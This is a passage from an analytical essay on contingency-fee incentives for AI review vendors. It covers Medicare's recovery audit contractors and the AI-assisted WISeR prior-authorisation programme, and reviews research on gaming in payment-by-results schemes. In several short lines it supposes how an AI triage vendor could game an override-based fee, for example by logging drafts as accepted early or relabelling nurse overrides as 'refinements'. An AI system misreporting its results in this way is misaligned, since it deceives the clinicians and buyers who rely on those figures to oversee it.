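Both experiments used short written stories and asked people for individual opinions, whereas real jurors hear evidence and deliberate together. But a doctor's fear of being sued can affect what she does even if it is inaccurate. If she believes an override will look bad in court, she has another reason to accept a doubtful output, which benefits a vendor paid for acceptance.

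Bernstein and colleagues also found that knowing about the AI's errors could make people more lenient. In the brain-bleed case, fewer participants sided with the patient when they knew how often the AI raised false alarms. A hospital that measures and records its AI's false alarms may therefore make it safer for its doctors to disagree with the system.

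## Medicare contractors whose fees depend on reversals

The hospital's override clause is imaginary, but Medicare, the public insurer that mainly covers older Americans, has a real arrangement like it. Medicare pays private companies a fee for finding treatments it shouldn't pay for, and they lose the fee if an appeal body reverses the decision.

Since 2005, Medicare has paid some companies fees that depend on reversals of their decisions, mostly for work by human reviewers. In January 2026 it began a second programme with such fees, WISeR, in which the companies use AI. In both programmes, doctors or hospitals usually seek the reversals.

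### Recovery audit contractors

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, used to pay its claims contractors only for their costs, which gave them little reason to search for mistakes. In 2003 Congress ordered a trial of recovery audit contractors (RACs), companies that re-examine claims Medicare has already paid and keep a percentage of any money it recovers.

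According to the Congressional Research Service's *Medicare’s Recovery Audit Contractor (RAC) Program*, the trial ran from March 2005 to March 2008 and returned $693.6 million to Medicare. When the programme went national in 2009, the contractors' shares ranged from 9% to 12.5%. They also earn fees for finding underpayments, so they have some reason to look for underpayments as well as overpayments.

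A provider, meaning a doctor, hospital or equipment supplier, can appeal a contractor's finding at five levels. The regional company that processes Medicare's claims hears the first appeal, and an independent contractor hears the second. The third goes to an administrative law judge, the fourth to an appeals board and the fifth to the federal courts.

During the trial, contractors had to return their fee if the provider won at the first level of appeal, but kept it if the provider won later. GAO, Congress's audit agency, reported in *Medicare Recovery Audit Contracting* (2010) that CMS chose this rule partly to attract companies to the trial. Providers complained that the rule led contractors to make questionable findings. For the national programme, CMS made contractors return the fee if the provider won at any level.

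Most reversals happen at the first level of appeal. In fiscal year 2022, providers won at least part of 24,269 first-level appeals and 7,123 appeals at the second and third levels. Under the trial's rule, contractors could have kept their fees on the 7,123, or 23% of the total.

Even the stricter rule only takes back what the contractor earned. A contractor with a 12% share that questions a $1,000 payment earns $120 if the finding stands and nothing if the provider wins. It would also earn nothing by leaving the payment alone. A finding with a 50% chance of standing is therefore worth $60 on average, and the contractor profits if pursuing it costs less than that. Similarly, under the contract that pays only for accepted drafts, the vendor does best by answering every time.

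The trial had at least one serious failure. Rehabilitation hospitals in California reported that a contractor was rejecting nearly all their claims for patients recovering from joint replacements. CMS had an independent reviewer check a sample, and the reviewer disagreed with 40% of the denials. CMS then told the contractor to stop reviewing those claims. The sample came from a category that had already drawn complaints, so the 40% figure doesn't apply to the contractor's other work. It also doesn't prove that the fee caused the bad denials, though a contractor with a flat fee would have had less to gain from them.

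### Three reversal rates from the same appeals

People on both sides of the argument over RACs can cite a reversal rate that supports their position. The trial figures below come from the Congressional Research Service. The others come from CMS's *Appendices* to its report on fiscal year 2022, the latest on CMS's list of annual reports.

| | Trial, with appeals up to August 2008 | Fiscal year 2022, first-level appeals |
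|---|---|---|
| Overpayments found or collected | 525,133 | 208,770 |
| Appeals | 118,051 | 57,466 |
| Appeals that providers won, at least in part | 40,155 | 24,269 |
| Share of appeals that providers won | 34% | 42% |
| Reversals as a share of all overpayments | 7.6% | 11.6% |

The 11.6% is approximate because some of the appeals decided in 2022 concerned findings from earlier years. CMS collected $464.7 million in 2022, and providers won back $115.7 million, or 25%, at the first level of appeal. This dollar rate is the best guide to what reversals cost the contractors, since their fees are a share of the money.

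A contract that refers to "the reversal rate" without specifying a denominator is therefore likely to cause problems. GAO reports that CMS set the national contractors a target of less than 10% of claims "overturned on appeal" in the first year and less than 5% in the second. The trial's reversal rate would have met the first-year target if calculated as a share of all findings, but missed it by a wide margin if calculated as a share of appeals.

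Reversal rates can also depend on who hears the appeal. In 2022 one contractor, Performant, made all the recoveries for medical equipment such as wheelchairs. Two companies decided the first-level appeals. Noridian ruled at least partly for the supplier in 34% of its cases, and CGS in 26%. They cover different parts of the country, so their cases may have differed, but some of the gap could come from how strictly each company judges. The same problem arises when one nurse overrides more drafts than another.

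### How a contractor can be 98% accurate and lose 42% of appeals

CMS also has an independent company check a random sample of each contractor's decisions. In 2022 the contractors' accuracy scores ranged from 96.8% to 98.9%. A 2% error rate would mean that about 4,200 of the 208,770 overpayment findings were wrong, but providers won nearly six times that many first-level appeals.

One likely explanation is that the appeal bodies saw more evidence. Medicare's home health programme has a similar gap. Its reviewer, a regular Medicare contractor, had an accuracy score of 97.7% in fiscal year 2024, according to LeadingAge, an association of care providers. In the same year, the share of first-level appeals that providers won rose from 35.4% to 51.6%. According to the trade publication Home Health Line, CMS said the most common reason for a reversal was that the provider had sent documents missing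 from the first review.

This comparison is good evidence that a high reversal rate doesn't prove contingency fees corrupt reviewers. Medicare pays its regular contractors for the cost of their reviews, and this contractor still lost half of its appeals. The comparison also suggests that a reviewer paid a reversal-based fee can lose money because of a provider's missing paperwork.

Home Health Line describes the 51.6% as a share of "denied claims", which would mean that appeal bodies had reversed more than half of all denials. LeadingAge describes it as a share of first-level appeals, which is far less alarming. If providers had appealed one denial in ten, for example, appeal bodies would have reversed only about 5% of denials.

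But the accuracy scores are imperfect too, because the independent company may apply the rules as strictly as the contractors do, while the appeal bodies may be more forgiving. The scores and reversal rates alone don't show how much of the gap comes from new documents and how much from different standards.

### Appeals that take years

Reversals also arrive late. When the trial ended in March 2008, appeal bodies had reversed 4.6% of the contractors' findings. By the end of August the figure was 7.6%, although the contractors had made no new findings. If CMS had paid a bonus in March for keeping reversals under 5%, the contractors would have received it even though the rate passed 5% by the end of August.

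GAO noted in 2010 that the appeals process could take more than two years, and the delays later got worse. By the mid-2010s, hundreds of thousands of Medicare appeals were waiting for an administrative law judge, partly because recovery audits had produced so many. In 2018 a federal court ordered the government to clear the backlog by the end of fiscal year 2022.

A long wait discourages appeals. If a provider appeals quickly, Medicare can't take the money back until after the second-level decision, but it can then take it while the provider waits for a judge. A large hospital may be able to afford this, but a small practice may give up, and the contractor then keeps its fee whether or not the finding was right. Provider associations also told GAO that their members may not appeal when an appeal would cost more than the money at stake.

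### The targets in the 2025 contract

CMS's *Statement of Work (SOW)*, the 2025 contract terms for three of the programme's regions, still requires a contractor to refund its fee if it loses an appeal at any level. It also bars the contractor from sending an invoice until it has won at least partly at the second level or the provider has failed to appeal in time.

The contract sets two targets. The contractor should have an accuracy rate of at least 95% in the independent audits, and should win at least 90% of first-level appeals. It earns small bonuses for exceeding them, and a separate bonus for reviewing recent claims. For a contractor with a 15% share, the largest possible bonuses are:

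| What earns the bonus | Addition to the 15% share | Extra pay per $1,000 recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 100% accuracy | 1 percentage point | $10 |
| No losses in first-level appeals | 1 percentage point | $10 |
| Reviewing a claim within six months of payment | 1.5 percentage points | $15 |

A contractor can thus earn more by being prompt than by being perfectly accurate. CMS favors promptness because providers learn more from corrections to recent claims. But the accuracy bonus is small compared with the $150 the contractor earns from the finding itself.

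Contractors may be unable to earn the appeals bonus on most findings. In 2022 they won between 52% and 58% of first-level appeals, depending on how one counts dismissed appeals. CMS calculates the rate separately for each type of review, so a contractor might still qualify on some types. A contractor that improved from 55% to 75% would get no bonus, though it would have fewer fees to return. CMS can also limit a contractor's work or end the contract if it performs badly.

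A contractor can win more appeals by arguing them well, without making better findings. The contract requires it to join as a full party in at least half of the cases that reach a judge, which lets it call and cross-examine witnesses. Skilled advocacy helps Medicare when the finding is right, but it also protects the contractor's fee when the finding is wrong. In Holmström's model, such advocacy can be e₂, work that improves the measure without improving the decisions.

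Providers also get 30 days to discuss a finding with the contractor before Medicare adjusts the claim. If the contractor drops a weak finding during this period, the provider avoids an appeal and the contractor avoids a loss that would count against it. This arrangement is sensible, but it leaves some of the contractor's mistakes out of the official reversal rate.

### What WISeR does

The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR, moves the review ahead of treatment. Since 1 January 2026, doctors in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington have needed advance approval to be assured that Medicare will pay for 13 kinds of service. The services, which CMS considers prone to fraud, waste or misuse, include steroid injections for back pain, electrical nerve stimulators and, in some regions, skin substitutes for chronic wounds. CMS plans to run the programme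 until the end of 2031.

Six technology companies review the requests for WISeR, and CMS invited them to use AI. They get a share of the spending they avert. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, contrasts this with the pay of Medicare's regular contractors, who are reimbursed for the cost of their reviews.

There is a reasonable case for paying these contractors this way. Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, which can encourage them to order too many, as Yaver (2026) acknowledges in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, an otherwise critical essay. A reviewer paid a flat fee could reduce its work by approving everything.

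### How CMS calculates the fee

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* sets out the calculation for a request that the company refuses. CMS starts with a regional benchmark, the average amount that Medicare spends per encounter on that service in that area. It then applies a discount, a payment rate and a quality adjustment based on the company's accuracy and timeliness. If each step is a simple multiplication, the fee is:

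fee = benchmark × (1 − discount) × payment rate × quality adjustment

For example, if the benchmark is $1,000, the discount is 10%, the payment rate is 15% and the company's quality score is good enough to avoid a cut, the fee is $1,000 × 0.9 × 0.15 = $135. These percentages are invented for illustration.

A doctor can also skip the request, perform the procedure and send a bill. The company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it. If it denies the claim, CMS replaces the regional benchmark with the amount Medicare would have paid.

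Several rules protect doctors and patients. The company gets no fee if it approves the request on resubmission or if the provider wins an appeal, and CMS can take back a fee it has already paid. The company can earn only one fee per patient for a given service, however often the doctor resubmits. A licensed clinician must review every refusal, and doctors can ask to discuss a resubmission with a clinician. They can resubmit as many times as they like, and the company bears the cost of handling each resubmission.

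### What a doubtful refusal is worth

The company earns nothing for approving a treatment, but for refusing one it earns, on average, the fee multiplied by the chance that the refusal stands, minus the cost of the clinician's time and any resubmissions. CMS argues that the single fee and the cost of resubmissions encourage companies to decide correctly the first time. Whether they do depends on the price of the treatment and how persistent doctors are.

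Suppose the company refuses a request that meets Medicare's rules. The clinician's review costs the company $40, while an automatic approval would have cost almost nothing. Some doctors resubmit, which costs the company another $40, and all of those who resubmit get approval. The rest give up.

| Benchmark for the treatment | Fee if the refusal stands | Average profit if half of doctors resubmit | Average profit if 80% resubmit |
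|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $135 | $7.50 | −$45 |
| $20,000 | $2,700 | $1,290 | $468 |

The cost of resubmissions is a deterrent for the cheaper treatment but hardly matters for the expensive one, where the fee is 20 times larger and a clinician's time costs the same.

The single-fee rule stops a company from earning $135 three times by refusing the same patient three times. But the company still has a reason to refuse a resubmission, because approving it means giving up the fee from the first refusal. In the cheaper example, refusing again after another $40 review lets the company keep the $135.

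The quality adjustment is also fairly weak. Low scores reduce the companies' payments by only 5% to 10%, according to *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026), written for the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). Suppose a company with a perfect score has 1,000 refusals that stand. If it became less careful and took a 10% cut, it would need about 111 more such refusals to earn the same total in fees, or about 53 with a 5% cut.

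This leaves out the threat of stronger penalties. CMS says it regularly audits the companies and can withhold payment, demand a corrective action plan or remove a company from the programme. If a company hopes to stay until 2031 and thinks CMS would act, it has much more to lose than 10% of this year's fees.

The clinician's review is probably a weaker safeguard than it sounds. MedPAC (2026), a commission that advises Congress on Medicare, describes the companies as conducting the medical reviews themselves. If the AI suggests a refusal and the clinician overrides it, the company conducting the review loses the fee. The reviewer at the imaginary hospital at least worked for the buyer. This doesn't mean that WISeR's clinicians approve refusals against their judgment.

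### Why few refusals are likely to reach an appeal

Medicare's formal appeals apply to claims, and a claim exists only after a doctor has performed a procedure and billed for it. To appeal a WISeR refusal, the doctor must therefore provide the treatment, knowing that Medicare will probably not pay for it, and then wait for the denial. A doctor might risk this for a cheap injection but is much less likely to for an expensive implant.

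Providers facing a recovery audit are in a stronger position because the patient has already had the treatment and the only question is who keeps the money. In 2022 the average amount at stake was about $2,200. Even so, providers in the original trial appealed only 22.5% of findings. Doctors would probably appeal WISeR's refusals less often. In the lawsuit over UnitedHealth's nH Predict software, the plaintiffs put the appeal rate at about 0.2%.

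A basic weakness of fees that depend on reversals is that even accurate appeal bodies can't correct refusals that doctors don't appeal. Suppose doctors appeal against 2% of wrongful refusals and win 90% of those appeals. The company then loses its fee on 1.8% of its wrongful refusals and keeps it on the other 98.2%, unless the doctor succeeds on resubmission.

Resubmission is easier but still takes effort, sometimes from the patient too. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle rancher who for several years had driven two and a half hours each way for a quarterly back injection. In February he learned on arrival that he now needed approval. He got the injection on a second trip about a month later. He didn't go back when his clinic asked him to come a third time to answer questions about how he felt.

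Confusing or slow paperwork can affect a company's pay even if the company doesn't want patients to give up. Some doctors and patients will drop out, and any refusals they leave unchallenged will look the same in the payment records as correct ones.

### The records released in September and October

EFF sued CMS in March 2026 for documents about WISeR and published about 1,000 pages on 8 September. EFF says the documents show that two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix Health, refused more requests than it approved.

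These numbers are a reason to investigate, but they don't measure how many refusals were wrong. CMS chose services that it thought doctors overused, so a high refusal rate could be correct. EFF doesn't report how many refusals doctors later got reversed, and that number would undercount the wrong refusals if many doctors gave up.

The records are clearer about delays. Companies were supposed to answer within 72 hours, but they missed this deadline for many requests, one of which waited 83 days. The fee doesn't explain the delays well, because a company earns nothing from a request it hasn't decided, and lateness lowers its quality score. A rushed launch seems a more likely cause. About a month before the start, Innovaccer, the company for Ohio, told CMS that its software wasn't ready. It said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready, which would have earned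 it no fees.

On 27 October EFF published a further batch, including letters that CMS had sent to four of the six companies between January and March. Hanson summarises them:

- Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some of them for as long as 23 days.
- Zyter, in Arizona, had not sent any decision letters to providers or patients.
- Virtix, in Washington, had sent blank or incomplete letters, and CMS wrote that its "denial patterns" raised questions about whether it was following the programme's guidance.
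- Innovaccer had missed an extended deadline for opening its online portal, and CMS threatened to withhold its payments.

Genzeon replied that it took full responsibility and had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a compressed start, since it had joined about a month after the others, and said its problems were technical and hadn't affected clinical reviews. The release contained no written replies from Virtix or Innovaccer. EFF says Virtix had to submit a corrective action plan, while Hanson says Innovaccer did, and they could both be right.

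CMS has publicly answered the criticism by saying that clinicians make the decisions to recommend non-payment and that WISeR doesn't change what Medicare covers, according to The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026). This describes the rules fairly, but it doesn't answer the objection that a company may apply unchanged rules more strictly when it earns money by refusing.

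The letters show that CMS noticed problems quickly and put its concerns in writing, which is some evidence that penalties beyond the 5% to 10% cut are a real threat. They don't establish that any patient lost necessary care or that any company refused requests in order to earn fees. They also cover only the first three months, when new systems often go wrong.

The best evidence of harm so far is longer waits. In an April survey by the state hospital association, 16 Washington hospitals reported that procedures they used to complete in about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to get approved. Hospitals dislike prior authorisation and have a reason to stress its drawbacks, but a delay that long is hard to explain by exaggeration alone.

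### What happened to the use of the services

A study by Neprash and Barnett, published in the medical journal JAMA on 26 October, compared the six states with others over WISeR's first six months. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, reports that steroid injections for back pain fell by about 15% relative to the other states, and other targeted services by about 20%. Use of services outside the programme didn't change significantly, so a general fall in medical care in the six states is unlikely to be the cause. Because the data included patients who weren't on Medicare, the effect on Medicare patients may have been larger.

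CMS hoped for the fall, and its critics feared it. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* notes that the study can't determine whether patients needed the care they didn't get. WISeR saved money either way, and the companies' fees would be the same. But it spared people needless injections if most of the missing ones were useless, and left people in pain if many were useful.

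Some of the fall probably came from doctors who stopped making requests. If they stopped ordering treatments that didn't help, that would be the best result for Medicare, but the companies would earn nothing from it because they are paid only when they refuse a request or deny a claim. A company that taught every doctor in its state to follow the coverage rules would therefore earn no fees. CMS counts inadequate education of providers as poor performance, which suggests that it doesn't expect the fee to encourage companies to teach them.

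### WISeR in Congress

The stakes would rise if CMS expanded the programme. A June 2025 planning document among the records lists possible additions, including air ambulances, cancer treatment and MRI scans. Some are urgent, so a doctor might have no time to resubmit. They can also be expensive, so the company would earn more from each refusal.

Congress has come close to stopping WISeR. In May, GAO concluded that the document launching it effectively gave the companies authority over some payment decisions, and that CMS should have submitted it to Congress before it took effect. In June, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would have barred federal money for the programme, but the bill then stalled. *House committee takes step toward blocking Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) described the committee's approval as another sign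 of lawmakers' concern.

In July, the Senate voted 46 to 50 against taking up a Democratic resolution to repeal WISeR. The vote followed party lines (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). Congress later passed a stopgap spending law that left the programme running. That law expires on 11 December 2026, and Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January.

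## What payment by results has done in medicine and public services

Medicare's contractors are part of a much longer history of payment by results. Governments and insurers have tied money or reputation to measured results in addiction clinics, job centres, hospitals and doctors' surgeries, and researchers have had decades to study the effects. There seems to be no comparable study of an AI vendor paid by overrides, so these schemes are the best guide to how such a vendor might respond.

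People in these schemes improved their numbers mainly by selecting clients likely to do well, reporting results favourably, relabelling bad results, excluding awkward cases from the count, and concentrating on cases near a threshold. Some people did none of this, and a few schemes brought real improvements.

A better number after a scheme starts doesn't show which of these happened. The more convincing studies compare the results with a group outside the scheme, or with a second record that the people being paid had no reason to distort.

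### Selecting clients who will do well

In the early 1990s, the US state of Maine began tying its contracts with addiction-treatment programmes to their results. According to the review *Association of Alternative Payment and Delivery Models With Outcomes for Mental Health*, the state assessed each organisation's performance annually and could make the next year's contract more or less favourable. A programme could improve its results by treating people with milder problems.

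Shen (2003) tested whether programmes did this, using admission and discharge records from Maine for the fiscal years 1991 to 1995. The state's Office of Substance Abuse paid for some clients. Medicaid, the public insurer for people on low incomes, paid for others, who served as the comparison group. After the Office tied its contracts to results, the share of its outpatient clients in the "most severe" category fell by 7%, while the share among Medicaid clients rose by 2%. A general fall in the severity of addiction in Maine is therefore an unlikely explanation.

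Lu, Ma and Yuan (2003), in *Risk selection and matching in performance-based contracting*, interpret the same contracts more favourably. They found that programmes referred clients to each other more often and that treatment intensity better matched the severity of the illness. Their estimate of "dumping", or getting rid of difficult clients, was positive but not statistically significant.

Both findings can be right. If an outpatient programme sends a man with severe alcoholism to a residential clinic, the share of severe outpatients falls whether the programme wanted to help him or to protect its results. Shen's outpatient figures can't show whether such patients ended up somewhere better, and Lu and colleagues' estimate is too uncertain to rule out dumping.

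Maine introduced a second contract in fiscal year 2008, with a base payment, bonuses, penalties and quarterly reviews. This time there was no sign of selection, since clients became more severely ill at programmes with and without the incentives. But waiting times, which the state wanted to shorten, rose in both groups, and 90-day retention at outpatient programmes fell by 4.6 percentage points relative to programmes outside the scheme. The second contract had so little effect on anything it was paying for that it's hard to credit it with preventing selection.

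Delaware had better results after it began paying outpatient addiction programmes in 2002 for filling their places and keeping clients active in treatment. The review reports that waits became shorter and clients stayed longer, even though clients seemed to be getting more ill. A later Delaware contract paid the state's only detoxification provider for moving frequent patients on to further treatment. More of them moved on, but only 8% of those treatment episodes reached the intended length, which was 60 days for most outpatients and 30 for most residential patients.

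Employment programmes face a similar problem. In *Making Government Accountable*, Courty and Marschke (2003) describe an American scheme set up under the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982. More than 620 local centres trained poor people for work and had wide discretion over whom to admit. The Department of Labor wanted to know how much training raised people's earnings. It couldn't observe what trainees would have earned without training, so it used simpler measures, such as the share who had a job on the day they left the programme.

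Suppose Ann has an 80% chance of finding a job without training and 85% with it, while Ben's chances are 20% and 45%. Training raises Ben's chances five times as much as Ann's, but a centre that wants a high employment rate should admit Ann. The Department partly corrected for this by setting each centre's target according to the local job market and the kind of people it enrolled, so a centre full of people like Ben would get a lower target. But the correction can use only recorded characteristics, and a caseworker who meets two applicants with identical records may still be able to tell which is keener to work.

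Koning and Heinrich (2013), reviewing contracts for moving people from welfare into work, report some evidence that payment by results raises measured performance, often with distortions. Some governments have gone back to fixed payments or brought the service in-house. They may have done so because of gaming, disappointing results or politics, so the reversals are weak evidence of selection.

A triage vendor would be selecting its clients in this sense if its system drafted levels only for patients whose levels nurses rarely dispute.

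### Reporting results favourably

Maine's clinicians also reported the results that their programmes' contracts depended on. Lu (1999), in *Separating the True Effect from Gaming in Incentive‐Based Contracts in Health Care*, tried to work out how much of the reported improvement was real.

The method treats a client's true outcome as a hidden quantity that influences several measures. Clinicians can distort some of these in their reports, but at least one must be objective. If reported abstinence rises by ten percentage points after the contract starts, but the objective measure changes only as much as it would with a true rise of four points, the other six points are due to a change in reporting. Lu found evidence of such a change in Maine, and the finding held up under most of the checks on the method's assumptions.

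The method depends on the objective measure, because it would misclassify real progress as gaming if the contract led clinicians to help people in ways the measure didn't pick up.

*Financial Incentives and Gaming in Alcohol Treatment* (Lu and Ma, 2006) compared what clinicians had reported to the state with data from medical records for about 700 episodes of alcohol treatment between 1990 and 1995. Clinicians overstated clients' drinking at the start of treatment and understated it at the end.

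Small distortions of this kind add up. If a woman drinks on four days a week when she starts treatment and on two when she leaves, her true improvement is two days. If her clinician records five and one instead, neither entry would look suspicious on its own, but the reported improvement doubles to four days.

An earlier evaluation by Commons and colleagues found that the contract made programmes more efficient and effective. The evidence of misreporting doesn't refute this, but some of the reported improvement may not have been real.

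Sometimes the reports are true and the service still doesn't improve. *Selecting effective incentive structures in health care* describes an experiment by Roski and colleagues in which American medical practices could earn bonuses for identifying smokers and advising them to quit. Staff recorded smoking status for more patients but didn't give more advice.

### Choosing when to record a result

The job-training centres could raise their employment rate without falsifying records, because the rate depended on whether each trainee had a job on one particular day. People who have just left training often move in and out of work, so the choice of day greatly affected the rate.

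Suppose a trainee has a job on 40% of days. If the centre must record his status on the last day of his course, it has a 40% chance of recording a success. If it can check on three dates, far enough apart for the results to be independent, and close his file as soon as it finds him working, the chance rises to 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, even though he is no more employable.

In *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, Courty and Marschke (2004) asked whether this strategic reporting was only bookkeeping or also took resources, such as staff time, away from training. They found that it had a negative effect on the programme's true goal. The centres were rewarded with only modest increases in their budgets, so gaming doesn't seem to require large sums.

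In their 2003 paper, Courty and Marschke describe a cycle in which the Department of Labor introduced a measure, local managers learned to game it, and the Department found out and revised it, which sometimes gave managers new ways to game it. Managers had the advantage because they worked with the rules every day, though the Department could also learn, slowly.

It couldn't easily have measured the real benefits of training instead. An experiment that randomly offered or denied training to applicants at just 16 of the centres took seven years and, by one estimate, cost over $21 million. Results that slow are of little use for deciding this year's payments, which makes quick measures tempting.

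Courty and Marschke, in *A General Test of Gaming*, propose a way to detect gaming without observing it directly. A researcher compares how closely a measure correlates with the organisation's true goal before and after rewards depend on that measure. If the correlation falls, people have probably found ways to raise the measure without serving the goal. Their data from a public organisation fitted this pattern.

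The imaginary hospital could use the same test. Before it signs the clause, it could check whether blind review finds more wrong drafts in months with more overrides. If that correlation disappears once the vendor's fee depends on overrides, the hospital should be suspicious. A new group of nurses could also weaken the correlation, so the test isn't conclusive on its own.

Under an override clause, a vendor could do the equivalent of choosing the day by logging a draft as accepted when the nurse first saves the form, before a doctor has had time to change it.

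### Calling a bad result something else

Since 2012 Medicare's Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program has penalised hospitals whose patients return too often within 30 days of going home. At first it covered patients treated for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. According to *Assessment of Hospital Readmissions From the Emergency Department*, the penalties came to more than $500 million in 2017. Readmissions fell, but researchers still disagree about why.

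Part of the fall came from changes in how hospitals recorded illness. Medicare compares a hospital's readmissions with the number it would expect given how ill the patients are. Suppose 20 of a hospital's patients return and Medicare expected 20, so the ratio is 1. If the hospital starts listing more of its patients' other illnesses, Medicare might expect 22 returns. The ratio then falls to 0.91, although the same 20 people came back.

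In 2011 Medicare changed its electronic claims format, which let hospitals list up to 25 diagnoses instead of 10. *Readmissions and costs among younger and older adults for targeted conditions* reports that this change accounts for 48% of the measured fall in risk-adjusted readmissions for the targeted conditions. Hospitals weren't necessarily gaming the measure, because the government made the change and the extra diagnoses may all have been accurate.

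A hospital could also avoid a readmission by keeping a returning patient "under observation". She may spend the night in an ordinary hospital bed, but she is billed as an outpatient. If 20 of every 100 discharged patients return, the hospital can lower its readmission rate from 20% to 15% by keeping five of them under observation instead of admitting them. Emergency doctors could also lower the rate by becoming less willing to readmit anyone who had recently gone home.

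Observation stays did become more common, but perhaps not because of the penalties. *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays* reports that readmissions began to fall in 2010, before there were any penalties or clear rules. They fell further at hospitals exempt from the programme than at those it covered, and about as much in Canada, which had no such programme. The paper offers several broader trends as a more plausible explanation, including better tests, more home care and more use of observation.

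Hospitals with many Medicare patients had more to lose, so a strong incentive effect should have been clearest there. *Association between Medicare’s Hospital Readmission Reduction Program and readmission rates across hospitals* found no difference in the fall in readmission rates between hospitals where Medicare patients filled a large share of the beds and those where they filled a small share. An earlier study of 144 hospitals in New York had found the same. The simpler of two possible explanations is that the programme didn't do much, in which case it didn't cause much relabelling either. The other is that every hospital tried equally hard to avoid the stigma of a penalty.

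The most serious charge against the programme is that it caused deaths by leading hospitals to turn away some patients who needed a bed. Wadhera and colleagues reported in 2018 that deaths in the 30 days after discharge rose among patients with heart failure or pneumonia after the programme began, though not among heart-attack patients. In a paper the same year, Khera and colleagues found that these deaths had already been rising and that the trend didn't change when the programme started.

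The disagreement is largely about what would have happened without the programme. Hospitals admitted fewer people over these years, so the patients they did admit may have been sicker and more likely to die regardless of the penalties. The evidence that the programme had little effect on readmissions also makes a large effect on deaths less likely, though it doesn't rule out harm at particular hospitals.

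An AI vendor could relabel overrides by having its software record a nurse's change from level 4 to level 3 as a "refinement".

### Leaving cases out of the count

In 2004 Britain's National Health Service began to pay family doctors' practices for meeting 146 quality indicators, such as the share of heart patients whose blood pressure was under control. An average practice could earn about £130,000 a year by meeting them all. The rules let doctors exclude a patient from an indicator on any of nine grounds, including terminal illness, an allergy to the drug, refusal of treatment and failure to attend after three invitations.

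The exclusions removed a doctor's financial incentive to press tablets on a dying patient, but they also let practices reach a target by excluding patients rather than treating them.

For the blood pressure indicator, a practice earned nothing until it had controlled the blood pressure of 25% of eligible patients. Its reward then rose in a straight line to a maximum of 19 points at 70%. For example, a practice with 100 eligible heart patients, 60 of whom had their blood pressure under control, would earn about 14.8 points.

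| What the practice does | Patients under control | Patients excluded | Measured rate | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 60 | 0 | 60% | 14.8 |
| Treats ten more successfully | 70 | 0 | 70% | 19 |
| Excludes 15 with high readings | 60 | 15 | 70.6% | 19 |

At the 2005/06 price of £124.60 a point, an average practice would earn about £530 more in either the second or the third row than in the first, but patients benefit in only one of those two.

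Gravelle, Sutton and Ma (2008), in *Doctor behaviour under a pay for performance contract*, looked for gaming through patient exclusions at 916 Scottish practices, using 65 performance indicators. A high exclusion rate isn't enough to prove gaming. Practices excluded 27.6% of heart patients from the beta blocker indicator, the highest rate of any indicator, but beta blockers are unsuitable for many people. Also, 96% of practices had reached the maximum reward on that indicator the year before, so most had nothing to gain from excluding more patients.

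The researchers therefore compared practices that had missed the maximum on an indicator in the first year with practices that had reached it. Only the first group could expect to earn more by excluding patients in the second year, when the payment per point also rose by more than 75%. That group excluded 8.55% of patients. After allowing for differences in illness, poverty, ethnicity and other characteristics, Gravelle and colleagues estimate that it would have excluded 7.25% without the incentive.

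On these figures, about 15% of the first group's exclusions were due to the incentive. The paper's summary gives a lower estimate of 10.9%. On either estimate, the great majority of exclusions seem unrelated to the incentive.

The main objection is that practices which missed a target may have had patients who were harder to treat and more often qualified for exclusion. The researchers therefore also compared different indicators within the same practice, and the effect was about half as large but still clear. This comparison removes the influence of anything that affects all of a practice's indicators equally, but not of problems specific to one group, such as its diabetic patients.

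Even practices that did respond to the incentive may not have been dishonest. A practice that had missed its target might have spent the next year sending three invitations to every patient who hadn't come in, and could then properly exclude those who ignored all three. These exclusions would look the same in the data as ones for which a doctor had invented a reason.

Practices could also adjust how many patients they reported as having a disease. Those already above the maximum benefited from reporting more, and they reported about 3.5% more than they otherwise would have. But this estimate roughly halved in the comparison within practices and was no longer statistically significant, so the evidence on exclusions is stronger. The published version, *Doctor Behaviour under a Pay for Performance Contract* (Gravelle, Sutton and Ma, 2010), likewise uses differences both between and within practices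 to study exclusions, but only differences between practices to study reported disease.

More reassuringly, Tim Doran and colleagues found in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that practices rarely excluded patients to disguise missed targets and that allowing exclusions improved the scheme, according to Contemporary Pediatrics' *Exception Reporting Improves Pay-for-Performance Benefits* (2008). The median exclusion rate was low, at 5.3% initially and 4.5% by 2008/09, although 1% of practices initially excluded more than 15% of their patients.

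The pattern across indicators also looks mostly legitimate. The median was 2.7% for indicators that only required a measurement, 5.7% for those that required a result such as lower blood pressure, and 10% for those that required a treatment. We would expect this pattern from honest doctors, since they can weigh nearly every patient, but some patients can't take a particular drug.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because gaming can be rare across a scheme and still be noticeable among the people who stand to gain from it. Practices had missed the maximum in only a quarter of the Scottish cases. An extra 1.3 percentage points in those cases is about a third of a point overall, which is easy to miss when the typical rate is around 5%.

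Scottish doctors also did a good deal of unpaid work. Practices above the maximum payment threshold in 2005/06 could have treated 11.8% fewer patients without losing income. They may have been unsure where they would finish, but concern for patients probably explains more of the extra work.

A vendor could persuade the hospital not to count changes by trainee nurses, or changes to drafts based on incomplete vital signs, as overrides.

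### Working to a threshold

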